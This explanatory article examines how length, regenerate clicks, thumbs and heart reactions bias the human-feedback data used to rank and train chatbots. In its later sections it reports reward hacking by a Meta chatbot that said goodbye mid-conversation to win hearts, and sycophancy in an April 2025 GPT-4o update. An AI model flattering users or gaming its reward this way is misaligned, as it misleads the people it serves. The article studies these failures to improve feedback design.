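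The first row is a length-controlled win rate, the win rate the formula predicts for two answers of the same length. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares models' answers, also reports a length-controlled result. According to LMSYS, AlpacaEval measures length on a scale where, beyond a certain point, a bigger length gap makes almost no further difference.

The fit needs comparisons in which relative length varies. If the verbose model's answers were always one unit longer, votes between it and the terse model couldn't show whether people liked the length or the content. g would have to be estimated from other pairs of models, and the estimate might not apply to this pair.

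On the real leaderboard, controlling for length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI uses a similar method, and its adjustment for length alone dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Both Gemini models wrote unusually long answers.

### When the adjustment removes real quality

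Suppose two models each beat the terse model 60% of the time, and both write answers one unit longer. One pads its emails with pleasantries, while the other adds the repair deadline. The formula gives both an adjusted win rate of 54% because it accounts for length but not content. The adjustment is a mistake for the second model, since people preferred its emails for a good reason.

LMSYS acknowledges this problem with adjusting for length, giving the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Scale AI's adjustment for loading time may have a similar flaw. Claude models with extended reasoning are slower than the same models without it, but do better on hard questions. The adjustment lowered their rank, even though the reasoning may have caused both the delay and the better answers.

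Sometimes the user asks for a particular style. When Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, it found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that many of these answers came from prompts such as "Roast me". A model that follows such a request well shouldn't lose credit for its tone.

Using a single coefficient also means assuming that length matters equally for every task and person. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site stopped adjusting its search leaderboard by default, because style had different effects there. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight people in PRISM gave length, but couldn't estimate individual weights well from a median of six conversations per person. A team could more realistically fit separate coefficients for broad types of task, such as code, search and advice.

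### Experiments on length

Experiments can separate length from content in a way that past votes can't. The right experiment depends on the decision.

To measure the shortcut, an editor can write a concise and a padded version of each answer that make the same points, and the software can randomly choose which one is compared with a rival answer. If the padded versions win more often, the extra words are gaining votes without adding content. The measured effect can then replace the coefficient in the regression. For example, if padding an answer by one unit raised its win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 52%, g would be about 0.08. The verbose model's adjusted win rate would then be 58% instead of 54%, so it would keep most of its lead. Someone has to check that the two versions make the same points, and an editor's padding may not resemble a chatbot's.

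To choose a default, a developer can randomly assign a system prompt that asks for brief or detailed answers. This shows what users will think of the product under each setting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length itself, because the prompt changes content too.

A third experiment keeps the text the same and varies how much effort it takes to read. Some people see both answers in full, and others see them in short scrolling panels. If the longer answer wins 55% of votes in full view and 65% in short panels, the extra ten points can't come from its content. If its win rate doesn't rise, the result is harder to interpret. A short panel may hide the repair deadline at the bottom of the longer email, which would lower its win rate and could cancel out the effect of the shortcut.

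### Matching and balancing pairs

Another approach is to show people only pairs of similar length, as Shi and colleagues did. Length then has little influence on the vote. But the data can't show whether a question is better answered in 50 words or 500, and a reward model trained on the data still has to score answers of both lengths. Matching also favours questions that the two models answer at similar length, and those may not be typical.

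Balancing keeps the length differences but discards votes until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this with mixed results. On Stack Exchange, it removed the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting chatbot wrote shorter answers, which AI judges preferred to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On the human-labelled data, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the AI-generated dialogues, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing also shares regression's weakness, because some of the discarded votes may have gone to longer answers that were more complete. The researchers also tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward during training, but on two of the three datasets, training then failed to raise the reward.

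### Choosing the defaults

A company testing a product should use the system prompt, panel size and formatting that its customers will get, and report the unadjusted result. For a general comparison of models, it makes sense to give every model the same instruction about length and formatting, display all the answers the same way and set the token limit high enough that it rarely cuts one off. Evaluators should then report the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. If a model leads in both, length doesn't affect the conclusion. If the order differs between the rankings, a padding experiment on those models will be more informative than another regression.

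For reward model training, matched pairs are a useful supplement to ordinary ones because they force people to choose on something other than length. Separate questions about accuracy and completeness may also help, though the evidence is weaker for people than for AI judges. Zhang and colleagues found milder format biases in a dataset where GPT-4 had scored four named qualities, and suggest the specific questions were the reason. *Style Over Substance* found that rating several qualities separately improved AI judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

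## Reading the regenerate button

A regenerate button lets the user decide when a second answer appears, whereas the developer decides this in a side-by-side comparison. The user may want another answer for several reasons. Suppose the tenant clicks the button under the first draft of her boiler email.

| Why she clicked | What this implies about the first answer |
|---|---|
| The draft was bad | It fell short of what she expected |
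| She was curious whether the chatbot would write the same thing twice | Very little |
| She wanted several versions to choose from | Very little, and she may go back to the first |
| The draft never loaded | Nothing, because she didn't read it |
| The chatbot refused, and she hoped it would give in | She disliked the refusal, which may still have been right |

A developer can't tell these cases apart using a log that records only the click. Counting every click as a rejection of the first answer will be correct for the bad draft but wrong for most of the other cases.

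### Retries after an error

The clearest complaints are about ChatGPT's follow-up question from 2023, "Was this response better or worse?" *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complains that the question also appeared after server errors, when the first attempt had produced only an error message and there was nothing to compare. It asks for an "other" option. *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, a second post, adds that "better" could refer to speed or content, and that only speed makes sense after a network failure. It suggests skipping the question after errors or stating that it is about content.

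Two posts can't show how often this happened, but the errors wouldn't average out, because any answer is better than an error message and most people who replied would presumably say "better". If the server had finished writing the first answer before the connection failed, the log might contain two complete answers and a vote between them, although the user had read only one.

The question probably collected a lot of votes. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey, 62.9% of respondents said they had given feedback after regenerating, compared with 76.0% who had used the thumbs up or down buttons and 29.0% who had written a comment. These figures overstate ordinary use because the survey targeted people who had given feedback.

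### How Chai turned retries into labels

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters such as friends, mentors and fictional heroes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour instead of paying annotators. According to a Chai Research blog post, the app sent more than 70 million responses a day at the time. Users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%.

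The researchers tried three ways of labelling a response as good or bad. Under the retry rule, a response counted as bad if the user regenerated it and good otherwise. Under the ending rule, the last response before the user stopped replying, or sometimes the last few, counted as bad. Under the star rule, a response counted as good if its rating reached a chosen number of stars out of four.

The chatbot, a 2021 model called GPT-J that the company had tuned on novels, generated several replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. In a 30-day test, separate groups of new users received replies chosen by different reward models, and a control group had no reward model. The table gives changes relative to the control group. Retention is the share of users still active on day 30.

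| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the retry label's lead over the ending label is probably real. But the ending label looks far better when judged by conversation length. Most of the company's other tests used conversation length because retention takes a month to measure. In those tests, labels based on two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, and a four-star label made no clear difference.

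Training on retries reduced retries no more than training on endings did, which is odd. If people retried mostly because something was wrong with the reply, a model trained to predict retries should have prevented them best. Many users may have been exploring different turns in a story, which no choice of reply would prevent. Or the two labels may have marked many of the same bad replies.

These results also come from an app where people more or less want a long conversation, but the tenant wants an email. If the second draft is good, she copies it and leaves, and the ending rule labels that draft bad.

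### Regeneration in recent systems

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Meta, gives regeneration a much smaller role. It describes 15 versions of the company's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It mentions regenerating as one of the behaviours that indicate a user's experience, but not among the five signals it lists as tested: continuing within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. The researchers found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences. They kept only the models that predicted continuation and thumbs-up, and used them to help select training examples. They describe how to use such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

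*When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku of Adobe, 2026) examines an AI assistant in the design tool Adobe Express that can search for templates and also generate or edit designs. The paper argues that retries are a poor measure of the search component, because users retry when the search worked but the generated design was bad, and don't retry when the model compensates for a failed search.

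Their data include a related signal, reformulation, in which the user makes a new request instead of clicking a button. In August 2026, the reformulation rate was 44.4% in the assistant's chat and 33.1% in the ordinary template gallery. A team that treated reformulation as failure would conclude that the chat did worse. Liang and colleagues think most chat users were refining a design they could already see, with requests such as "make it bluer". They infer this from how rarely the assistant searched, and the inference is plausible.

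The same data show that a label based on leaving can be unreliable. When someone exported a design after leaving the chat, the system recorded the export in a new session and counted the chat as abandoned. The share of chats with a "meaningful action" ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions the researchers counted.

### Why the second answer tends to win

Votes after regeneration are a biased way to compare models, even if everyone reads both answers and votes honestly. Suppose users regenerate only the worst 20% of a model's first answers to a prompt. If we rank the model's answers by percentile, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, the rejected first answers lie between 0 and 20, with an average of 10. The second answer comes from the same model and can fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so it is better 90% of the time.

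This is a selection effect. The second answer wins because users asked for it only when the first was bad. If half of the regenerated pairs instead come from people who retry at random, the second answer is better in 50% of those and 90% of the rest, or 70% overall. More generally, if a share w of the pairs comes from dissatisfied users, the second answer wins

50% + 40% × w

of the time.

Now suppose a company uses model A for first answers and tries model B only when someone regenerates. If B is identical to A, it will still win 70% to 90% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry model will score it 0.8 to 2.2 points higher. B can win most of the votes even if it is much worse than A. Suppose B's answers have the same spread of quality as the worse half of A's. B would then beat a randomly chosen answer from A only 25% of the time, but it would win 80% of the comparisons with A's worst 20%.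 If half the retries were random, B would still win 52.5% of the votes.

The 90% figure is based on the assumption that quality varies between answers to the same prompt. If users mostly regenerate on prompts that the model always handles badly, the second answer will be about as bad as the first, so its advantage will shrink. A company therefore can't correct its results by subtracting a standard amount.

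For training a reward model, the selection matters less as long as both answers come from the same model. The second answer is better in most of these pairs, so an honest vote for it is a correct label. Recording every click as a win for the second answer, without a vote, is riskier because 30% of the labels will be wrong if half the retries are random. Using a different model for the second answer is riskier still. If B uses more bullet points than A, the winning answer will usually have more bullet points, and the reward model may learn to favour them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a few hundred pairs in which the answer with a list consistently won were enough to create such a bias.

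### Modelling the alternatives

A choice is informative only in relation to the alternatives the person had. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this idea to many kinds of human feedback to robots. The analyst first lists the options the person could have chosen, including those that nobody displayed, and then works out what each option leads to. If R(c) is the value of what option c leads to, the probability of choosing c is

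P(c) = e^(β × R(c)) / (the sum of e^(β × R) over every available option)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two answers to choose from and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The regenerate button resembles a robot's off switch. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so she must prefer stopping to whatever it was about to do. A user who regenerates a draft could have kept it, so she would rather wait for an unknown draft than use this one. Her click can't show that she prefers the second draft to the first, because the second doesn't exist yet. She is comparing the first draft with what she expects to get. Only her later behaviour, such as keeping the second draft or going back to the first, shows which of the two she prefers.

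The available options affect how often people click. Suppose the draft is good but gives the wrong date. After subtracting the effort each option takes, using the draft as it stands is worth 1 to her, regenerating is worth 1.5, and correcting the date by hand is worth 2.5. With β equal to 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Version of the app | Use the draft | Regenerate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
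| No way to edit | 38% | 62% | Not available |
| With an edit box | 14% | 23% | 63% |

People regenerate the same draft almost three times as often when they have no edit box. An analyst who wrongly assumed that everyone could edit would take the 62% regeneration rate without the box as a sign that editing couldn't fix the draft.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, fuller packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. They then simulate robots learning from people's routes through small grid worlds containing lava, and vary how the options the robot assumes differ from the ones the person really has.

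In most simulations the mistake didn't change the robot's behaviour. The results were worst, with an average loss of 2.06, when the robot wrongly assumed the person had the best option and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options but she still lacked the best one. In the extreme case, the person chose the worst option in the robot's assumed set, so the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

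The same thing happens when a user retries after a network error. The tenant never saw the first draft, so she was choosing between an error message and another attempt. An analyst who assumes she saw the draft will wrongly conclude that she rejected it, and the mistake is greater if the draft was good.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, since that makes the worst case less likely. Their advice is based on simulations of people who always chose their best option, and the peanut example shows that assuming too many options can also mislead. A chatbot company can identify a user's options more easily than a robot can, because it can log which controls each user had and whether the answer loaded. It still has to guess whether the user noticed the controls.

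The same reasoning applies to edits. Chai's blog post says an edit typically means the user is very frustrated after several retries. That may be true in role-play, but the tenant is more likely to edit a draft that is nearly right and to regenerate a hopeless one. Labelling every edited response as bad would then penalise some of the best drafts. It is safer to infer only that she preferred her version to the chatbot's. Jeon and colleagues treat a person's improvements to a robot's movements the same way.

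They also point out that users choose which type of feedback to give, which they call a meta-choice. If the tenant could have typed "make it firmer" but clicked regenerate, perhaps she couldn't say what was wrong or thought the bad reply was just chance. Learning from that choice requires a model of why people prefer one kind of feedback to another, and neither paper tests such a model on chatbot users. The formula also assumes that a new edit box would draw users from the other options in proportion to how often each is used, but it would probably draw mainly people who would otherwise regenerate.

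### Written complaints compared with clicks

Typing a complaint takes more effort than clicking the regenerate button, but it can explain what was wrong. Rephrasing the question has elements of both, and *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) counts it as feedback.

How common such messages are depends heavily on the definition. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and, counting requests for clarification, classed 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search all 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found them in only 12.8%. Automatic detection is also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues had the smaller GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39%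 of what it marked as feedback wasn't.

The messages do reveal a good deal about users. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints than before praise, so people were mostly complaining about the answers themselves. Praise was not always trustworthy, because the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were thanking the model for complying with a request it should have refused. A model trained to repeat praised responses would learn from those cases too.

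Training on complaints helped only with short questions, and on longer ones it could do much worse than training that ignored complaints. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to WildChat prompts and trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on them. On WildBench, a benchmark of longer questions, the model scored 56.2 when the prompts were chosen at random and the new answers ignored any complaints. It scored only 31.8 when the prompts had drawn complaints and the new answers tried to address them. On a benchmark of short questions, it scored 5.96 with the random prompts and 6.32 with the prompts that had drawn complaints.

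One likely reason is that a complaint adds information missing from the original prompt. If the tenant asks for an email and then types "make it firmer", the improved answer is a firm email. Training the model on that answer paired with only the original prompt teaches it to write firm emails for people who never asked for them. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

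*WildFeedback* reports better results from a similar method. It pairs each answer that drew a complaint with a new one written to suit the user's stated preferences, for a total of 20,281 pairs. Models trained on this data matched users' preferences better, but part of the test used a checklist of those preferences. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often favoured answers that ignored the complaint. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a reward model as the judge. Answers that addressed the complaint beat answers that ignored it 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't. A complaint therefore seems to be good evidence of what one user wanted, but weaker evidence of how a model should answer everyone who sends the same prompt.

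Regeneration avoids this difficulty because both answers respond to the same prompt, as most preference training requires. But the click doesn't show why the user wanted another answer. Richer records of behaviour may supply some of that context. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) had AI models infer usability problems from recordings of people using AI-generated interfaces. Of the four kinds of feedback it compared, this one produced the highest observed ratings in both families of models it trained. The recordings are much more informative than a single click because they show someone trying to complete a task.

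### Designing the button

The simplest improvement is to ask some users why they clicked, before the second answer can influence their reply. The choices could be "something was wrong", "I want another version", "it didn't load" and "it wouldn't help". Asking everyone would slow regeneration and lead some people to stop using it, so the software should ask only a small random sample. Once both answers are available, "Which would you use?" is clearer than "Was this better or worse?", provided that users can see both answers and can reply "either" or "neither". The answers should appear in random order to limit position bias.

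Retries after refusals need separate treatment. Users will probably vote for a second answer that complies even when the refusal was right, and training on those votes will teach the model to comply with requests it should refuse. Meta's annotators answered a separate question about whether a refusal was mistaken. A developer could ask reviewers the same question about a sample of refused prompts and leave votes on retries after refusals out of the preference data.

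To identify retries caused by errors, the app should record whether the text reached the user's screen. If it didn't, the app shouldn't ask the user to compare the two responses, and the developer should exclude the pair from training. The record of the retry is still useful to the engineers who maintain the servers.

To compare models, the software should choose at random which model answers first and, separately, which answers second. The results below are for the example where B never exceeds A's median, assuming users regenerate any answer below A's 20th percentile, whichever model wrote it.

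| First answer from | Share that users regenerate | Second answer wins if A writes it | Second answer wins if B writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The right comparison for B's 80% is A's 90% in the same position, not 50%, and it favors A. The regeneration rates also favor A, because users reject B's first answers twice as often. Comparing those rates is fair only if both models load equally reliably and users retry them equally often out of curiosity.

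Even if the company randomises the second model, it still gets votes only on prompts where someone regenerated. To learn about the other prompts, it can show a random sample of users a second answer they didn't ask for. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that by May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes asked users to choose between two answers. In the example, if everyone voted, the votes would match the true rates, with two answers from A splitting the votes evenly and B beating A 25% of the time. But many people who didn't ask for a second answer will ignore it. The extra answers also take computing time and give users more to read, but a small sample is enough to estimate how far off the votes after regeneration are.

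## Asking users for ratings and reactions

Unlike regenerating an answer, clicking a thumb, heart or star gives users nothing in return. Whether they click depends on how easily they can find the control, how much effort it takes and what they are doing at the time. Since most users don't click, a small change in any of these can alter which opinions reach the developer.

### How often people respond

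*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant for programmers at Google that had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every response. Over nine weeks, 372 developers took about 36,000 turns with it and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. That is roughly one rating for every two developers, even though the researchers excluded anyone with ten requests or fewer. They think developers had little motivation to interrupt their work to rate responses.

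Ratings are even rarer when the control is hidden. Users of the Meta AI chatbot have to press and hold a message to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages receive one. At the higher end, *From Metrics to Meaning*, a paper from Amazon, reports thumbs ratings on roughly 3% of questions to a chatbot.

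| Product and control | Share rated |
|---|---|
| Meta AI, heart behind a long press | About 0.1% of messages |
| Google's coding chat, thumbs on each response | 0.6% of turns, or 2% of conversations |
| Chai's role-play app, stars | 1% of responses |
| Amazon's chatbot, thumbs | About 3% of questions |

We can't tell how much of the variation comes from the controls, because the users and tasks differ too. The heart records only approval, while thumbs also record disapproval. As the Google row shows, the same clicks can produce a rate three times as high when it is calculated per conversation.

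People express opinions in their messages more often than they click thumbs up or down. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to detect sentiment in each developer's next message, and labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. The labels matched the researchers' own reading in 75% of the cases they checked. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative message, so the two methods mostly captured feedback on different turns.

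The balance of praise and complaint varies by product and topic. In ChatGPT conversations, satisfied follow-up messages outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than four to one in July 2025. Over the preceding year, the ratio was more than seven to one for self-expression and 2.7 to one for technical help. A developer who didn't account for topic could conclude that the model was worst at technical help, when people may complain more readily about code that doesn't run.

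### What the control makes easy to say

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey, 53% of people who had used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons said they did so at least about half the time they used the chatbot. Among people who had written comments, only 26% said they wrote one that often. Both figures are too high for ordinary users, but the gap makes sense because writing a comment takes more effort than clicking a button.

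Effort also affects who responds. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, although the association was weak. Written feedback may therefore come disproportionately from people who resemble the developers. Respondents who had never used any of the feedback features most often said it was because they didn't know the features existed.

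By May 2024, ChatGPT had replaced the text box that followed a thumbs-down with a set of categories. Categories are quicker to use and simpler to count, but they make some complaints easier to report than others. If the list includes "incorrect" and "too long" but not "too flattering", someone annoyed by flattery has to pick the nearest option, write an explanation or give up. The developer may then see few complaints about flattery and assume users don't mind it.

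### Why moderate opinions go missing

Online shops have collected voluntary ratings for much longer than chatbots have. Product ratings often form a J shape, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. This is partly because people mostly buy things they expect to like, and partly because buyers with strong opinions are more likely to leave a review. When everyone in an experiment reviewed the same music CD, the ratings had a single peak and a significantly lower average than the CD's J-shaped ratings on Amazon.

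In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that ratings on most platforms were highly polarised. They confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post, and showed that this makes the ratings less informative. Columbia Business School's *Why Online Reviews Are Mainly Positive* reports their advice to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the ratings.

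That advice doesn't apply to chatbots, because a response can attract many ratings just by provoking strong reactions. Suppose 1,000 tenants see a plain draft of the boiler email and another 1,000 see a jokey one. If everyone rated the draft they saw, both drafts would average 3.5 stars. But rating is voluntary, and 10% of the tenants who would give one or five stars leave a rating, compared with 2% of those who would give two or four and 1% of those who would give three.

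| | Plain draft | Jokey draft |
|---|---|---|
| People whose opinion is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars | 50, 100, 300, 400, 150 | 200, 100, 100, 200, 400 |
| Ratings recorded | 33 | 67 |
| Average of recorded ratings | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Five-star ratings recorded | 15 | 40 |

People like the plain draft and the jokey draft equally on average, but the average rating slightly favours the plain one and the count of five-star ratings strongly favours the jokey one. A heart button would also favour the jokey draft, because it counts only strong approval.

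Asking for ratings can bring in more people with moderate opinions. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2020) found that reviews became less extreme and more representative when companies asked customers for them. A chatbot's rating prompt could plausibly do the same, although a programmer fixing a bug is harder to interrupt than a customer reviewing a finished purchase.

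### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and then used it to train a chatbot. They wanted a signal that was common enough to provide plenty of data, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first active day. When the share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same difference in the other reactions, the odds were 5% higher with thumbs-up and 7% lower with thumbs-down.

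These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot are presumably more likely both to give hearts and to come back. In the later live test, the largest increase in the share of messages with hearts was from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the regression implies that an increase this small would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

The training data consisted of a million messages, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. A message with a heart was labelled 1 and every other message 0. The researchers included extra examples with hearts, which raised their share of the data from 0.1% to 10%. Labelling unmarked messages 0 treats a good answer that nobody marked the same as a bad one. The reward model's score therefore depends on how readily people give hearts as well as on whether they like the response.

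Suppose 80% of people like a correct email about a boiler and 80% like a warm goodbye, but those who like the goodbye are four times as likely to give it a heart as those who like the email. The reward model will predict four times as many hearts for the goodbye. Collecting more data would make that prediction more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model needs pairs of responses to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of comparisons and kept one response from each pair, labelled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. But annotators had judged every response in that dataset, so the test didn't measure the effect of labelling unrated responses as 0.

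To train the chatbot, the researchers combined the heart score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' judgments. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to the heart score, and randomly assigned each user to one version. Each version answered about a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
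| Weight on helpfulness, safety and hearts | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the three versions received roughly 1,000, 1,100 and 1,280 hearts. The reported 95% interval is about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version's 28% gain, and just under 1% to 19% for the moderate version's 9.7% gain. The calculation treats each prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. If the calculation accounted for this, the interval for the 28% gain would probably still exclude zero, but the interval for the 9.7% gain might not.

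### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often give hearts as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

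Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version. But its share of messages containing "bye" nearly tripled, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The moderate version had apparently learned the same habit to a lesser degree.

Goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2% more of its messages, and if each of those was twice as likely to get a heart, they would account for only about 2 of the 28 points. The rest seems to come mainly from tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Response length hardly changed, because the researchers had checked that the heart score was only weakly related to it.

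The heart score also penalised valid refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried removing such cases with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias. Both versions trained on hearts still gave slightly more unsafe responses than the baseline. The heart score was also a poor measure of whether a response was factual, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

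The reward model did predict hearts well. Across ten earlier models, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The prediction held up reasonably well even after training on the score: for the aggressive version, the score rose by 33% and hearts rose by 28%. A team that validated its reward model only by predicting future clicks would have found these results reassuring, even though helpfulness fell by 16%.

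The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. Meta did not keep a heart model in its later work on social chatbots. A designer who wants to keep a heart button could at least put a visible negative option beside it and leave unmarked messages out of the training data. Excluding those messages would remove the false zeros, but the remaining labels would still come only from people who chose to react.

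### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by April 27. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier model the next day.

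The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't quantify any of these effects, so we can't say how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

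OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial, but separate tests can miss a combined effect. Suppose the old reward scored a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifted the difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering reply. The candid reply would still lead by 0.6 points after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but with all three the flattering reply would win by 0.2.

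OpenAI's A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users, suggested that they liked it. None of the test's measures directly tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI's other tests didn't measure it either. A user who enjoys flattery will make a flattering model look better in both thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded positively.

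OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account adds that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and it proposes an early testing phase for users who opt in. These volunteers might notice problems that others miss, but they are also self-selected, so their approval shouldn't count as evidence of what most users think.

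### Approval before the consequences

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could lead people to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't their own or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Among more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe cases had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

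This could mean that people like such conversations, but it could also be a selection effect. Suppose 70% of people are happy with their conversation, whether it is risky or ordinary, and 3% of unhappy people leave a rating in either case. If 1% of happy people rate ordinary conversations, 44% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. If 2% of happy people rate risky ones, perhaps because these are more emotional, 61% will be. The researchers found consistent patterns across topics, so topic alone doesn't explain their result. But they had no ratings of safer responses to the same messages, so they couldn't show that people preferred the risky ones.

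Ratings were lower once people had seen the consequences. Some users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Interactions with signs that people had acted against their values had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average, though this is partly circular because the classifier often identified these cases from expressions of regret. Interactions in which people had adopted false beliefs still had an above-average share of thumbs-up, presumably because the users hadn't discovered the mistake. Asking for ratings later can therefore reveal regret, but not errors that users never notice.

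A tendency in thumbs data doesn't automatically carry over into a reward model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts with AI assistance and had a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, choose among up to 32 answers to each. This did not substantially change the rate of disempowering responses, although raw thumbs data might have suggested a stronger preference for them. However, the prompts were artificial, and a reward model that neither favours nor penalises disempowering responses won't make them less common.

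### When to ask

An always-visible rating icon doesn't interrupt users, and it lets them report a serious failure immediately. But users choose whether to rate and which responses to rate, so the developer learns most about responses that provoke a reaction.

A randomly timed prompt gives the developer control over the second of these choices. The software picks responses at random, asks users about them and records the probability of selection. Suppose a chatbot sends a million responses a day. If users click a permanent icon on 0.6% of them, the developer gets 6,000 ratings. If a prompt appears on 1% of responses and 30% of people answer, the developer gets 3,000. The smaller set is probably better for estimating overall satisfaction, because it includes more people who wouldn't have volunteered an opinion. It can still be biased, since 70% of those asked didn't answer.

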